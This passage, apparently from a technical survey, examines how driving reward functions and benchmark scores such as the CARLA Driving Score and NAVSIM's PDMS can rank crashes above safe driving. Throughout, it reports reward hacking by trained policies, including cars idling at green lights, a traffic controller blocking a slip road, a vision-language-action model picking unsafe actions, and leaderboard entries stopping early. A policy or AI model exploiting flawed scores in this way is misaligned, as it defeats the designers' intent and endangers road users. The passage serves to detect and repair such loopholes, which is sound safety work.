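The same comparison can explain a crash that has already happened in testing. Knox and colleagues compare the return of the failed drive with that of a minimally changed version, which the author expands into five steps:

1. Rewind the failed drive to a point where the car could still have avoided the crash.
2. Make the smallest change that avoids it, such as braking a second earlier, and let the other road users react.
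3. Continue the changed drive to its normal end and calculate both returns, with every term and ending rule.
4. If the failed drive has the higher return, the reward is at fault.
5. If the safe drive has the higher return, rerun the decision many times and compare the average returns before clearing the reward.

The last step matters because policies take gambles. At the junction with a three-second wait, the crash earns 3 points and the wait earns 10, so the reward seems to be in order. But a car that pulls out and gets across safely earns 16. If the chance of a crash is q, pulling out earns on average

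16(1 − q) + 3q = 16 − 13q

This exceeds 10 whenever q is below 6/13, so under the minimal reward it is worth risking a crash with a probability of up to 46% to save three seconds. A policy that pulls out with a 5% risk averages 15.35 points, so training worked correctly when it produced that policy. An auditor who stopped at the fourth step would blame the learning algorithm and order more training, which would only reinforce the habit. Under the complete reward without the time-to-collision term, the same calculation gives a limit of 24%.

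In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind the simulation by the minimum reaction time and run it again from there. They either look for other planner settings that avoid the collision or hand the car to a policy trained to choose the action least likely to end in failure. Full braking would be simpler than using such a policy, but it can cause a rear-end crash. The other vehicles also choose their actions again, because they couldn't respond to changes in the tested car's behaviour if they followed their recorded paths.

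Going back only one reaction time before a crash can hide a reward error. A car that enters a bend far too fast may have no safe option in the last second, so the crash looks unavoidable, although the mistake was the car's speed ten seconds earlier. The author would repeat the comparison from several earlier points. Removing everything irrelevant from the scene also helps. Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) generate the smallest scenario that still produces the same failure, which leaves fewer possible causes to examine.

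If the average returns also favour the safe choice, the reward is probably not the cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a checklist for finding other faults. If a simple scripted policy can reproduce an apparently impossible manoeuvre, the simulator has a bug. An auditor can also check whether all the values the policy receives are correct and whether the car carries out the action the policy chose. If those checks find nothing, the auditor can investigate the learning itself, for example by retraining the policy on more scenarios like the one that failed.

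When a vehicle scores several candidate plans and chooses one, it can choose an unsafe plan because of an error in the reward or in the predicted outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines both errors in models that turn images and instructions into actions. Sometimes the scoring program predicts a safety violation but the task score outweighs the penalty, which is a reward error, and sometimes it fails to predict the violation. Refusing every action with a predicted violation prevents only the reward error. With more candidates to choose from, the model selected more unsafe actions that the scoring program had predicted were safe. An auditor should therefore calculate the return from both the predicted outcome and the actual one. If the unsafe plan scores better only on the predicted outcome, raising the collision penalty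 won't help.

A faulty reward can be hard to distinguish from a faulty simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends changing the reward when the scoring rules favour the wrong behaviour, and changing the environment when the policy exploits a bug or a missing constraint, but it accepts that these cases overlap. In the Tartu experiments, for example, cars drove around the red-light line. Their reward ranked this detour above waiting, so comparing returns correctly identifies the reward as faulty. But the easiest fix is to lengthen the line on the simulator's map, without changing the reward formula.

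Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest a different diagnostic based on the network's attention. Their policy trained on the complete reward gave other road users 5.6% of its attention, compared with 4.2% under the minimal reward, and gave the planned route about half as much. This suggests that the reward affects what a policy monitors. But in the same 50 scenarios, the policy trained on the complete reward ended eight runs early by colliding or leaving the road, while the other policy ended none that way, so measuring attention is no substitute for comparing returns.

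### Assisted Robust Reward Design

Searching for misranked drives requires a measure of danger, and designers can't always write down everything they object to. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan use the designer's own revisions instead. Their program treats the current reward as a clue to what the designer wants and looks for scenarios that would reveal more. It works in a loop:

1. **The designer writes a reward.** The designer chooses weights that produce good driving in a few scenarios.
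2. **The program forms a belief about the true reward.** It keeps 500 possible sets of weights and gives more probability to those that would explain the designer's choice.
3. **The program chooses a scenario.** It samples 64 candidates and picks the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most.
4. **The designer revises the reward.** The designer watches how the car drives there and changes the weights until the behaviour looks right.
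5. **The program updates its belief.** It reweights the 500 possibilities in light of the revision and returns to the third step.

The belief depends on a model of how people choose rewards:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β Σ R\*(ξ))

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, w\* is the unknown true set, and ξ is the drive that w̃ produces in each scenario the designer considered. R\* scores that drive by the true weights. Under the formula, designers are more likely to write weights whose drives score well on R\* in those scenarios, and β sets how reliably the program assumes they do so. The formula doesn't cover scenarios the designer hasn't considered, so the program remains uncertain about them.

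To choose a scenario, the program calculates the mutual information, which is the expected fall in its uncertainty about w\*. Suppose it considers only two collision weights, 5 and 50, equally likely. On an empty road both produce the same drive, so the designer's reaction gives no information about which weight is right. Where a traffic cone narrows the lane, a car with the lower weight might squeeze past while one with the higher weight slows down. If the designer's revision clearly favours one weight, the program's uncertainty falls from one bit to zero.

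The designer can revise the weights to suit every scenario so far or only the new one. Earlier research found that the second option takes less work, but the method allows either.

#### Results

The test task was a merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six terms: speed, steering and acceleration effort, lane position, distance from cars, distance from obstacles, and staying inside the fences. He and Dragan first simulated the designer, using a known true reward to generate the revisions. They compared their method with picking scenarios at random and with picking the most difficult ones, meaning those with cars and cones close by.

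After nine rounds of revision, they measured regret, the share of the achievable true reward that the car failed to collect, in 500 new scenarios. Their method produced lower regret than both alternatives, however the simulated designer revised the weights. The scenarios it proposed also exposed more of the current reward's errors. Crowded scenes often exposed few errors, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with that kind of difficulty.

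The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. This test had no true reward, so they counted seven kinds of rule violation: speeding, driving too slowly, harsh control, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road and using the wrong lane. Rewards designed with the new method led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated its scenarios as better at revealing bad driving than the difficult ones.

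Some of the scenarios with the worst ratings broke none of the seven rules. In several of these the car narrowly avoided a collision, and a search for violations would have discarded them. Tailgating also passes every rule. He and Dragan conclude that counting violations is too narrow a way to look for edge cases. Their examples support this, although they chose them from the highest-rated scenarios. The near-misses are a reason for an audit to include distance and time to collision in D, and to show people some drives that pass every automatic test.

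#### Limits and later work

The other cars in these experiments kept a constant speed, and the tested car planned only ten steps ahead. A planner calculated each drive directly from the weights, so there was no policy to train. Choosing one scenario meant planning up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 drives, which took about four minutes. If each set of weights needed a newly trained policy, this step would take hundreds of training runs. He and Dragan regard combining the method with reinforcement learning as an open problem. The method also assumes that some set of weights on the existing terms produces good driving everywhere. A designer can add a missing term, but the program must then recalculate its belief from all the earlier revisions.

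*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea of choosing informative environments to learning a reward from demonstrations. Its experiments use mazes and simulated control tasks, so they don't show how well the approach works in traffic. *REvolve* (2024) automates the designer's work by having a language model write the reward terms, and people give feedback on the results. Its tests include driving in a detailed simulator.

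Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, come closer to what an auditor needs. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the current reward and compares its drives with those of a reference policy. People choose the better drive in each pair, and a neural network learns a correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g

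When the original reward ranks a pair of drives in the wrong order, the network could correct it by raising the reward for the better drive or lowering it for the worse one. The method favours lowering the worse drive's reward, since most known loopholes come from rewarding some behaviour too generously. It also discourages changes to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly.

The researchers tested this repair method on four tasks, one of them traffic control, using choices simulated from a known true reward. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, with fewer comparisons, though in traffic control it only equalled the one that learned a reward from scratch. Even a random reference policy gave a useful contrast. However, in the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. A repaired reward therefore needs the same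 checks as a new one, including the list of crash pairs.

### Searches that look for crashes

Most scenario searches for driving start from a finished policy and look for situations that make it crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted one such method from aircraft collision avoidance. A second learning program controls the surroundings, such as how pedestrians move and how noisy the car's sensor readings are, and learns to cause the most likely crash it can find.

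*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes the reward for that second program. At every step, the program loses points according to how unusual its disturbance is. If the run ends without a crash, it loses another 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre left between the car and the pedestrian. It therefore scores highest by causing a crash with ordinary behaviour.

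This reward is also flawed, because it gives full credit when a pedestrian walks into the side of the car, the most common kind of crash in the researchers' test. The researchers changed the reward to count a crash only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which define safe distances and the proper reaction when a gap becomes too small. In most of the crashes found afterwards, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. They also added a bonus for crashes unlike those already found, because the original search kept finding the same crash.

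Even a crash that is clearly the car's fault doesn't show that its reward is wrong. In one example from the improved search, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise. The car followed a fixed driving rule, not a learned policy, so no training reward could have caused the failure. Stress testing can also miss reward errors, because a policy that hasn't yet learned the dangerous manoeuvre its reward favours won't perform it in any traffic.

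| Search | What it varies | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Other road users and sensor noise | A likely crash by a finished policy |
| Avoidable-collision search | Traffic and the planner's settings | A crash that other settings would avoid |
| Assisted Robust Reward Design | Positions of cars and obstacles | A scenario that reveals what the designer wants |
| Search for misranking | Traffic and both drives | A dangerous drive that scores above every safe one |

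Searching for avoidable collisions comes closest to testing the reward. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a collision avoidable if some other configuration of the planner would have prevented it. Searching first for a collision and then for a configuration that avoids it worked poorly, because the search tended to find collisions so severe that no configuration helped. Searching for both at once found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the two-stage search found none. Wang et al. (2023) also pair each collision with a collision-free alternative.

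*Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that lists possible paths and drives the one with the lowest weighted cost. Reconfiguring the planner means changing the weights. If new weights prevent a crash, the old ones may have ranked a dangerous path above a safe one, but the new weights could also have helped by luck, for instance by making the car arrive a second later. Calculating the cost of both paths under the old weights would show whether those weights had misranked them.

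A search can also leave part of the formula untested. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019) proposes checking whether a set of tests exercises each weight in the cost function. If changing the weight for sharp curves never alters a decision in any test, those tests provide no evidence that the weight is right.

#### Progress towards automatic reward validation

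In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no complete framework for validating driving rewards, apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. They argued that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in complex traffic, and proposed tools that generate critical scenarios as a first step towards automating this check.

Those tools have improved since, especially at separating avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to write collision scenarios. It labels a crash avoidable if, at some moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 m of room to the side or enough room ahead to stop (about 9.2 m at 10 m/s). By this measure, 40% of the crashes it caused with CARLA's built-in driver were avoidable, and 84% with a learned driver on the same set-up. The stopping-distance formula leaves out reaction time,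 so the true shares may be lower. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) aims for a stricter standard, with formal conditions for when a collision is avoidable.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) criticises existing searches for concentrating on scenarios already close to a collision, and looks further from the moment of impact. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) uses generated crashes to retune a planner's settings, including its scoring weights for progress and timing. The retuned planner changed lanes more often, which helps when a car approaches head-on or from behind. Different generators exposed different weaknesses, so weights tuned on one generator's crashes still need testing on another's.

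These tools find a crash and, in some cases, a way to avoid it. To validate a reward function, an auditor also has to calculate the return it gives each of the two drives, which requires access to the function. A laboratory that receives only the finished vehicle can find the crash but can't check whether the reward function ranks it above the safe drive.

### Loopholes in trained policies

Some reward errors are discovered only because a policy has learned to exploit them. In a mild case from the survey by Knox and colleagues, a racing car always kept to the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, even though this made it slower.

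The cars that waited at green lights to collect the full speed reward at the next red benefited from CARLA's traffic lights, which stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the reward falls in proportion to the speed error. A car that never moves earns 30/35, or 86%, of the maximum, while one that drives safely at 80% of the target speed on an open road earns 80%. These proportions are illustrative, but they show how a reward can rank a car that blocks the junction above one that drives slowly but safely.

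Many of the policies Jaeger and colleagues trained on this reward eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still approached them more slowly than usual, presumably because this made them more likely to catch the next red. An observer could easily mistake this for caution. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), where the reward first appeared, reports that the speed term helped training substantially but also recommends changing it. In CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues removed the loophole by making the total reward finite, so that waiting earns nothing.

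In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a large reward for speed produced cars that accelerated until they crashed. Lowering the reward stopped this, but the cars later kept switching back and forth between lanes, so the researchers added a constant reward for staying on the right. The crashes may have been a training failure rather than a reward error. A fast car that didn't crash would have kept collecting reward, so the reward function may have ranked it first even though training didn't find it. The researchers could have checked this before changing the reward weights by comparing that car's return with the crashing car's.

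In a traffic-control task from the benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2022), a learned policy controls some of the vehicles near a motorway slip road. The aim is to keep journeys short for everyone, but the reward uses the average speed of all vehicles. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes how the policy learned to stop a car on the slip road for good. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, which keeps the average speed high, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive.

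For example, suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and 5 on the slip road. If letting the five merge slows everyone to 20 m/s, the average speed is 20 m/s. If the slip road stays blocked and the motorway runs at 30 m/s, the average is (20 × 30 + 5 × 0)/25 = 24 m/s, so the reward ranks the blockade higher. With only one car waiting to merge, the blockade would score higher still, at 28.6 m/s. But on an empty motorway, letting a car in slows nobody down, and the reward ranks merging first. Tests in light traffic would therefore have missed the error.

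## Checking the scores used to grade finished driving policies

Tests of the finished policy can catch a flawed reward, unless the score used to grade them has the same flaw. The CaRL reward ranks a car that crashes halfway along its route above one that stays parked. CaRL's designers judged the trained policies with the CARLA Driving Score, which ranks the two cars the same way, giving the crashed car 30 points and the parked car 0. A developer who compared the reward with the score would see that they agree and miss the error. Evaluation scores therefore need the same ranking tests as rewards.

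### The CARLA Driving Score

CARLA's public leaderboard sends each driving system along a set of routes, multiplies two numbers for each route, and averages the results:

Driving Score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route completed. P is a penalty factor that starts at 1, and until 2025 each infraction multiplied it by a fixed number. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets that number at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A collision doesn't end the drive, so a car can hit a pedestrian and keep collecting points.

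A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60, while a car that stops halfway without any infraction scores 50. People might disagree about which drive is better if the collision only scraped a mirror, but the penalty is the same for a crash at 70 km/h. A car that hits a pedestrian and completes the route scores 50, the same as the car that stopped halfway without an infraction.

The score also fails the comparison with a parked car. A parked car scores 0 and no drive can score less, so any policy that makes progress ranks at least as high, however often it crashes. The score therefore has no indifference point. It also rewards taking risks late in the route. Suppose a car has covered 90% of its route cleanly, and finishing carries a probability q of hitting a vehicle. Stopping scores 90 and continuing scores 100 − 40q on average, so continuing scores higher if q is below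 25%.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, trained a planner to imitate a rule-based expert, tested it on 36 routes of about 1.5 km and compared its results with those Jaeger and colleagues had published for the expert. The planner scored 74.7 and the expert 73, but the planner's pedestrian collision rate was 0.03, while the expert's was 0.00. The expert must have lost its points on other infractions. The difference in score is small, but a ranking by pedestrian collisions would put the expert first.

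### Stopping early to score higher

On long routes, multiplying the penalties gave developers a reason to stop their cars early. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed this for a car that commits infractions at a steady rate:

Driving Score ≈ 100 × x × I^(xL)

Here x is the fraction of the route completed, L is the route's length in kilometres, and I is the combined penalty factor for one kilometre of driving. Completing more of the route raises the score proportionally, but the accumulated penalties shrink it exponentially. After −1/ln(I) kilometres, driving further lowers the score. With their route length of about 10.3 km, stopping early scores higher than finishing whenever I is below 0.907.

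Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated an I of 0.43 for their own system, TransFuser++, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km. In practice, they set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km. On CARLA's validation routes, which average 12.39 km, this raised the score from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the system drove no better than before and route completion fell from 69% to 11%. None of the good entries on the public leaderboard had completed more than 18.1% of the routes, so they conclude that all of those entries stopped early, deliberately or not.

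For a simpler case, the author assumes one vehicle collision per kilometre on a 12.39 km route and no other infractions. I is then 0.6, and the best stopping point is just under 2 km. Stopping there scores about 5.8, while finishing the route scores about 0.2. These figures assume evenly spaced collisions. If collisions happen at random with the same average rate, the best stopping point is 2.5 km, where stopping scores 7.4 and finishing scores 0.7.

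The score is used to compare different drivers, and it can rank a worse one above a better one. A car that hits a vehicle every 2 km and finishes the route scores 4.2, but a car with twice that crash rate scores higher if it gives up after 2 km. Scoring the worse car higher for stopping than for finishing is arguably right, because it hits two vehicles instead of twelve.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised score, R × I, which uses the penalty per kilometre instead of the total penalty, so driving further at the same infraction rate always raises the score. Gerstenecker and colleagues adopted it for the long validation routes, where their planner scored 28.6, TransFuser++ 4.94 and the expert 61.55.

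CARLA chose a different remedy. In its announcement of Leaderboard 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, CARLA acknowledged that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their systems. The new penalty, given in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ counts infractions of type j and cⱼ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, 0.40 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. For a single infraction, this gives almost the same factor as before. The difference appears when infractions accumulate.

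The author applied all three formulas to the same drives on a 12.39 km route, counting only vehicle collisions. The normalised column uses the original factor of 0.6.

| Drive | Version 2.0 | Normalised | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway and stays there | 30 | 46 | 29 |
| Stops halfway without a collision | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Finishes with one collision | 60 | 96 | 59 |
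| One collision per km, stops after 2 km | 5.8 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| One collision per km, finishes | 0.2 | 60 | 10 |

Both revisions remove the advantage of stopping early, but they still rank a crash above parking, and a completed drive with a collision above half a route driven without one. The normalised score makes the second error worse because it spreads the penalty for one collision over the whole route. It even ranks a car that hits a vehicle every kilometre above one that stops halfway without hitting anything. Zimmerlin and colleagues used harsher penalty factors in their experiments, with 0.12 for a vehicle collision. This lowers the score of the car that hits a vehicle every kilometre from 60 to 12, but the completed drive with one collision still scores 84.

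Version 2.1 is also more lenient towards repeated crashes. A car that finishes the route after hitting ten vehicles used to score 0.6 and now scores 12.5, the same as a car that cleanly completes only an eighth of the route.

These cases matter because current systems crash often on the official routes. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, found that collisions made up most of TransFuser++'s infractions and also caused many of its timeouts. Adding a network that warns of collisions raised its Driving Score by 14%. But collisions per kilometre fell by only about 2%, from 1.65 to 1.61, according to Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*. Another version of the system had the same Driving Score as the original, 4.44, so the score alone would not show readers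 that it had 14% more collisions per kilometre. That difference could be chance, because each of the two rates rests on roughly 165 collisions.

### NAVSIM's scores

NAVSIM grades short plans instead of whole drives. The planner receives sensor recordings from a real car and produces one trajectory for the next 4 seconds. A simple simulator carries out that trajectory while the other road users follow their recorded paths. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) for one scene as

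PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

All five parts lie between 0 and 1:

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits one static object, such as a traffic cone.
- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
- **TTC (time to collision)** is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, assuming that it keeps its speed and direction.
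- **EP (ego progress)** compares the car's progress with what a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, could safely achieve.
- **C (comfort)** is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar measures stay within set limits.

*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact thresholds. A planner's final score is its average score over all scenes, usually multiplied by 100.

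If a car is already stationary and plans to stay there, NAVSIM doesn't count a collision against it, so the plan loses only the progress points and earns 7/12, or about 0.58. It can earn more where even PDM-Closed could advance less than 5 m, because NAVSIM then ignores low progress. A plan that hits another vehicle earns 0. Unlike the CARLA score, PDMS therefore ranks staying stopped above crashing.

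The weakness appears when a crash is possible but not certain. A planner that collides in 40% of scenes and is perfect in the rest averages 0.60, which is still above the parked plan. The two score the same at a collision rate of 5/12, or about 42%. Realistic progress lowers this threshold only slightly. Human drivers averaged 0.875 for progress in NAVSIM, and a planner that matched them could collide in 38% of scenes before it fell below the parked plan. At 10 m/s a scene covers 40 m, so by the formula for the indifference point, PDMS scores driving above parking even with a crash every 76 m. The scenes are deliberately difficult, so this figure isn't directly comparable with a crash rate on ordinary roads.

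Actual planners collide in far fewer scenes, but the formula still affects how they rank. By the author's calculation, a planner near the top of the table can offset one more at-fault collision per hundred scenes by gaining about 2.3 percentage points of progress. Among published planners, SafeDrive scored 99.5 for avoiding collisions and 84.3 for progress, while DriveSuprim scored 98.6 and 91.3. DriveSuprim lost almost three times as many points for collisions, but its PDMS was higher, at 93.5 compared with SafeDrive's 91.6.

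#### The newer version

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced NAVSIM v2 and its Extended PDMS (EPDMS), which adds penalty factors for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The weighted average now combines progress and time to collision, weighted 5 each, with lane keeping and two comfort measures, weighted 2 each. A parked plan loses only the 5 points for progress, so it scores 11/16, or about 0.69, which is higher than the 0.60 of the planner that collides in 40% of scenes.

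The benchmark also tests each planner in two stages. After the first 4 seconds, it gives the planner computer-generated views from places the car might have reached. Results from the places closest to where the first plan ended count most. The benchmark then multiplies the scores from the two stages. If the parked plan earns 0.69 at both stages, its combined score is 0.47. A planner that collides in 40% of scenes at each stage scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the collisions at the two stages are independent. If all its collisions happen in the same 40% of scenarios, it scores 0.60 and again ranks above the parked plan.

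The new version therefore corrects the order in most cases, but it still ranks driving above parking until the driving planner collides in 31% of the scenes at each stage. This limit also applies where developers use the score for single plans. For example, Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* describes a version for the open-source driving software Autoware that leaves out the second stage.

In the March 2026 table that Cao and colleagues published, an ideal parked score of 47 would have ranked sixth of 12 entries, counting itself, ahead of six planners that drive. A real stop-at-once plan would probably score less than 47, because many scenes start with the car moving and hard braking loses comfort points. Benchmark organisers could settle this by submitting such a plan and publishing its score beside the others.

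PDM-Closed, which receives perfect information about its surroundings, came first in that table with 56.6 and earned full marks for progress. DrivoR came second with 54.5, although it kept the required time to collision more often, in 98.6% of first-stage scenes and 90.5% of second-stage scenes, compared with 93.5% and 86.6% for PDM-Closed.

EPDMS ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one, which avoids penalising a car for going around an obstacle or for errors in the map. Cao and colleagues accept that this could also hide important failures, since human driving isn't always safe. An auditor should recalculate the collision part of the score without this filter and look at the scenes whose scores change.

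### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop rankings?

In an open-loop test, a planner's output doesn't affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the planner's decisions, and the planner has to respond to the resulting scene. Open-loop tests need far fewer resources, but a small steering error that goes unpenalized over 4 seconds can put a car in the wrong lane after a minute. NAVSIM's first version is open-loop with a short simulation added, and the second stage of v2 tests whether a planner can recover from small deviations.

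*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares planners' published NAVSIM results with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with 220 routes of about 150 m each. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Open-loop measure | Correlation with Bench2Drive's Driving Score |
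|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |
| Distance from the human driver's path | −0.36 |

The last row covers seven planners and the others eight. Distance from the human path is an error, so a useful measure would have a correlation close to −1. The correlation of −0.36 from seven planners is compatible with no relationship. PDMS does much better, ranking 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order as Bench2Drive.

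These figures cover only eight planners, so one or two changes in rank would alter them considerably. Most of the Bench2Drive scores also come from single runs, and scores for the same model can differ by about 5 points between runs.

SafeDrive moved the most, dropping from third by PDMS to fifth in the closed-loop ranking, although it had the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution and the resulting penalties for slow driving. Their data give this explanation little support. The Bench2Drive protocol they used reports slow driving separately from the Driving Score, and SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than the two planners that overtook it.

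Cao and colleagues found similar correlations in a larger study, which compared the closed-loop scores of 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator with a reduced form of EPDMS. The linear correlation was 0.89 when the reduced score used both stages and 0.83 when it used one. Distance from the human path again had almost no relationship with closed-loop performance.

Neither study measures how well a benchmark predicts safety, because the closed-loop scores have flaws of their own. Bench2Drive's Driving Score multiplies route completion by CARLA's penalty factors. PDMS reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score, so some of the agreement between those two comes from their shared formula. The correlation of 0.45 for collisions is especially hard to interpret. It could be weak because nearly all the planners scored between 98 and 99 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little to compare, or because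 the Driving Score depends heavily on progress.

A score can correlate well with closed-loop results and still misrank planners on safety. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler version of PDMS that multiplies NC, DAC and EP and drops the other two parts. It predicts the closed-loop order as well as PDMS does, with the same correlation of 0.90. But it gives a parked plan 0, the same as a crash, so it ranks a planner that always stays parked below one that collides in 99% of scenes and drives well in the rest. PDMS ranks the parked planner higher.

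### Using one score as both reward and test

Yang and colleagues write that post-training commonly uses PDMS or EPDMS directly as a reward. The planning method *CLOVER* (2026) links training and testing closely, using the official PDMS as its main measure of trajectory quality and NAVSIM as its benchmark.

A planner can also use the score to choose how to drive. DrivoR predicts the parts of the score for many candidate trajectories and follows the one with the best combined prediction. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduces DrivoR, reports that the version for NAVSIM v1 combines these predictions using the benchmark's own weights. For v2, the developers adjusted most of the weights and validated the change on one of the benchmark's practice sets. This is a reasonable way to win a competition, but it means that a high score partly reflects how well the planner predicts the score.

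A policy can learn to exploit an error in the score it is trained on, and a test that uses the same score can't detect this. Suppose post-training on PDMS moved a policy from SafeDrive's results to DriveSuprim's. Its PDMS would rise by 1.9 points, but its deductions for collisions would almost triple. Testing it with PDMS, even in new scenes, would show only the improvement. New scenes can reveal that a policy has memorised the old ones, but they don't change how the formula weighs progress against collisions.

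There is some evidence that policies with a high PDMS do less well on other tests. DriveSuprim's PDMS of 93.5 is close to the human drivers' 94.8, but it completed only 60% of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction. SparseDriveV2 completed more, 70%, with a lower PDMS of 92.0. The two benchmarks also differ in their images, traffic and difficulty, so the choice of score explains at most part of the difference in results.

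PDM-Closed is a more direct example because PDMS takes its formula from the one this planner uses to choose trajectories. It was the best planner with perfect information in nuPlan. When NAVSIM v2 added a second comfort measure, PDM-Closed met it in 36% of first-stage scenes, compared with 79% for an older planner trained by imitation. Similarly, the kind of reward that Jaeger and colleagues fitted to nuPlan's score made driving worse in CARLA.

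Training on a score can still produce real improvements. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, learned to predict parts of PDMS and used the predictions to choose its plans. It beat UniAD, a planner trained by imitation, by 3 points in NAVSIM and by 14 on Bench2Drive. These planners differ in many ways, so measuring the effect of training on PDMS would require training two copies of one model, only one of them on PDMS, and comparing their collisions in a separate closed-loop test.

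### A rule for choosing an independent score

The author suggests grading a finished policy with a score that correctly ranks every pair of drives the reward gets wrong, and that nobody has used to build the policy. An auditor can apply this in four steps:

1. Take the crash pairs and every other pair that the reward reversed or tied, and calculate the evaluation score for both drives. Reject the score if it also reverses or ties any of them.
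2. Find the score's indifference point, and reject the score if it accepts more crashes than the agreed target.
3. Ask the developers where they have used the score, including for choosing plans, tuning weights and selecting the final version of the network. A new weighting of the same parts is not an independent score.
4. Run the test in closed loop, in scenarios that the developers have not seen.

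None of the combined scores above passes the second step for a realistic target, and neither does Bench2Drive's success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction. A crash and a parked car both score 0, so a policy that succeeds on 80% of routes and crashes on the rest ranks above one that succeeds on 79% and stops safely on the rest.

Grading a policy on two separate numbers, collisions per kilometre (grouped by severity) and the share of trips completed, avoids the problem. Each needs its own threshold, set before the test. A car that stays parked then fails on trips completed, and a reckless car fails on collisions however many trips it completes.

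Checking the collision threshold takes far more driving than these benchmarks contain. All 220 Bench2Drive routes together cover about 33 km. If a policy completed them without a collision, we could be 95% confident only that it crashes less than once every 11 km on such routes. Checking a target of 500,000 km per crash in the same way would take about 1.5 million km without a crash. This is why approval tests estimate crash risk from selected scenarios and how often they occur.

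## Measuring a policy's crash risk with scenario-based tests

An auditor who suspects that a reward function misranks two policies must determine which policy is safer without using the reward. In scenario-based safety assessment, testers put each policy through chosen situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. They measure how often the policy crashes in each situation, then weight the results by how often that situation occurs in traffic. They need access to the vehicle or its software, but not to the reward function.

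The process has six steps:

1. Define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work.
2. Collect the scenarios that occur there, and count how often each one occurs.
3. Describe each scenario by a few parameters, and find their realistic ranges.
4. Choose test cases from those ranges.
5. Run the cases in simulation, on a test track and on public roads.
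6. Judge each run, and combine the results into an estimate of risk.

### From a described situation to a test case

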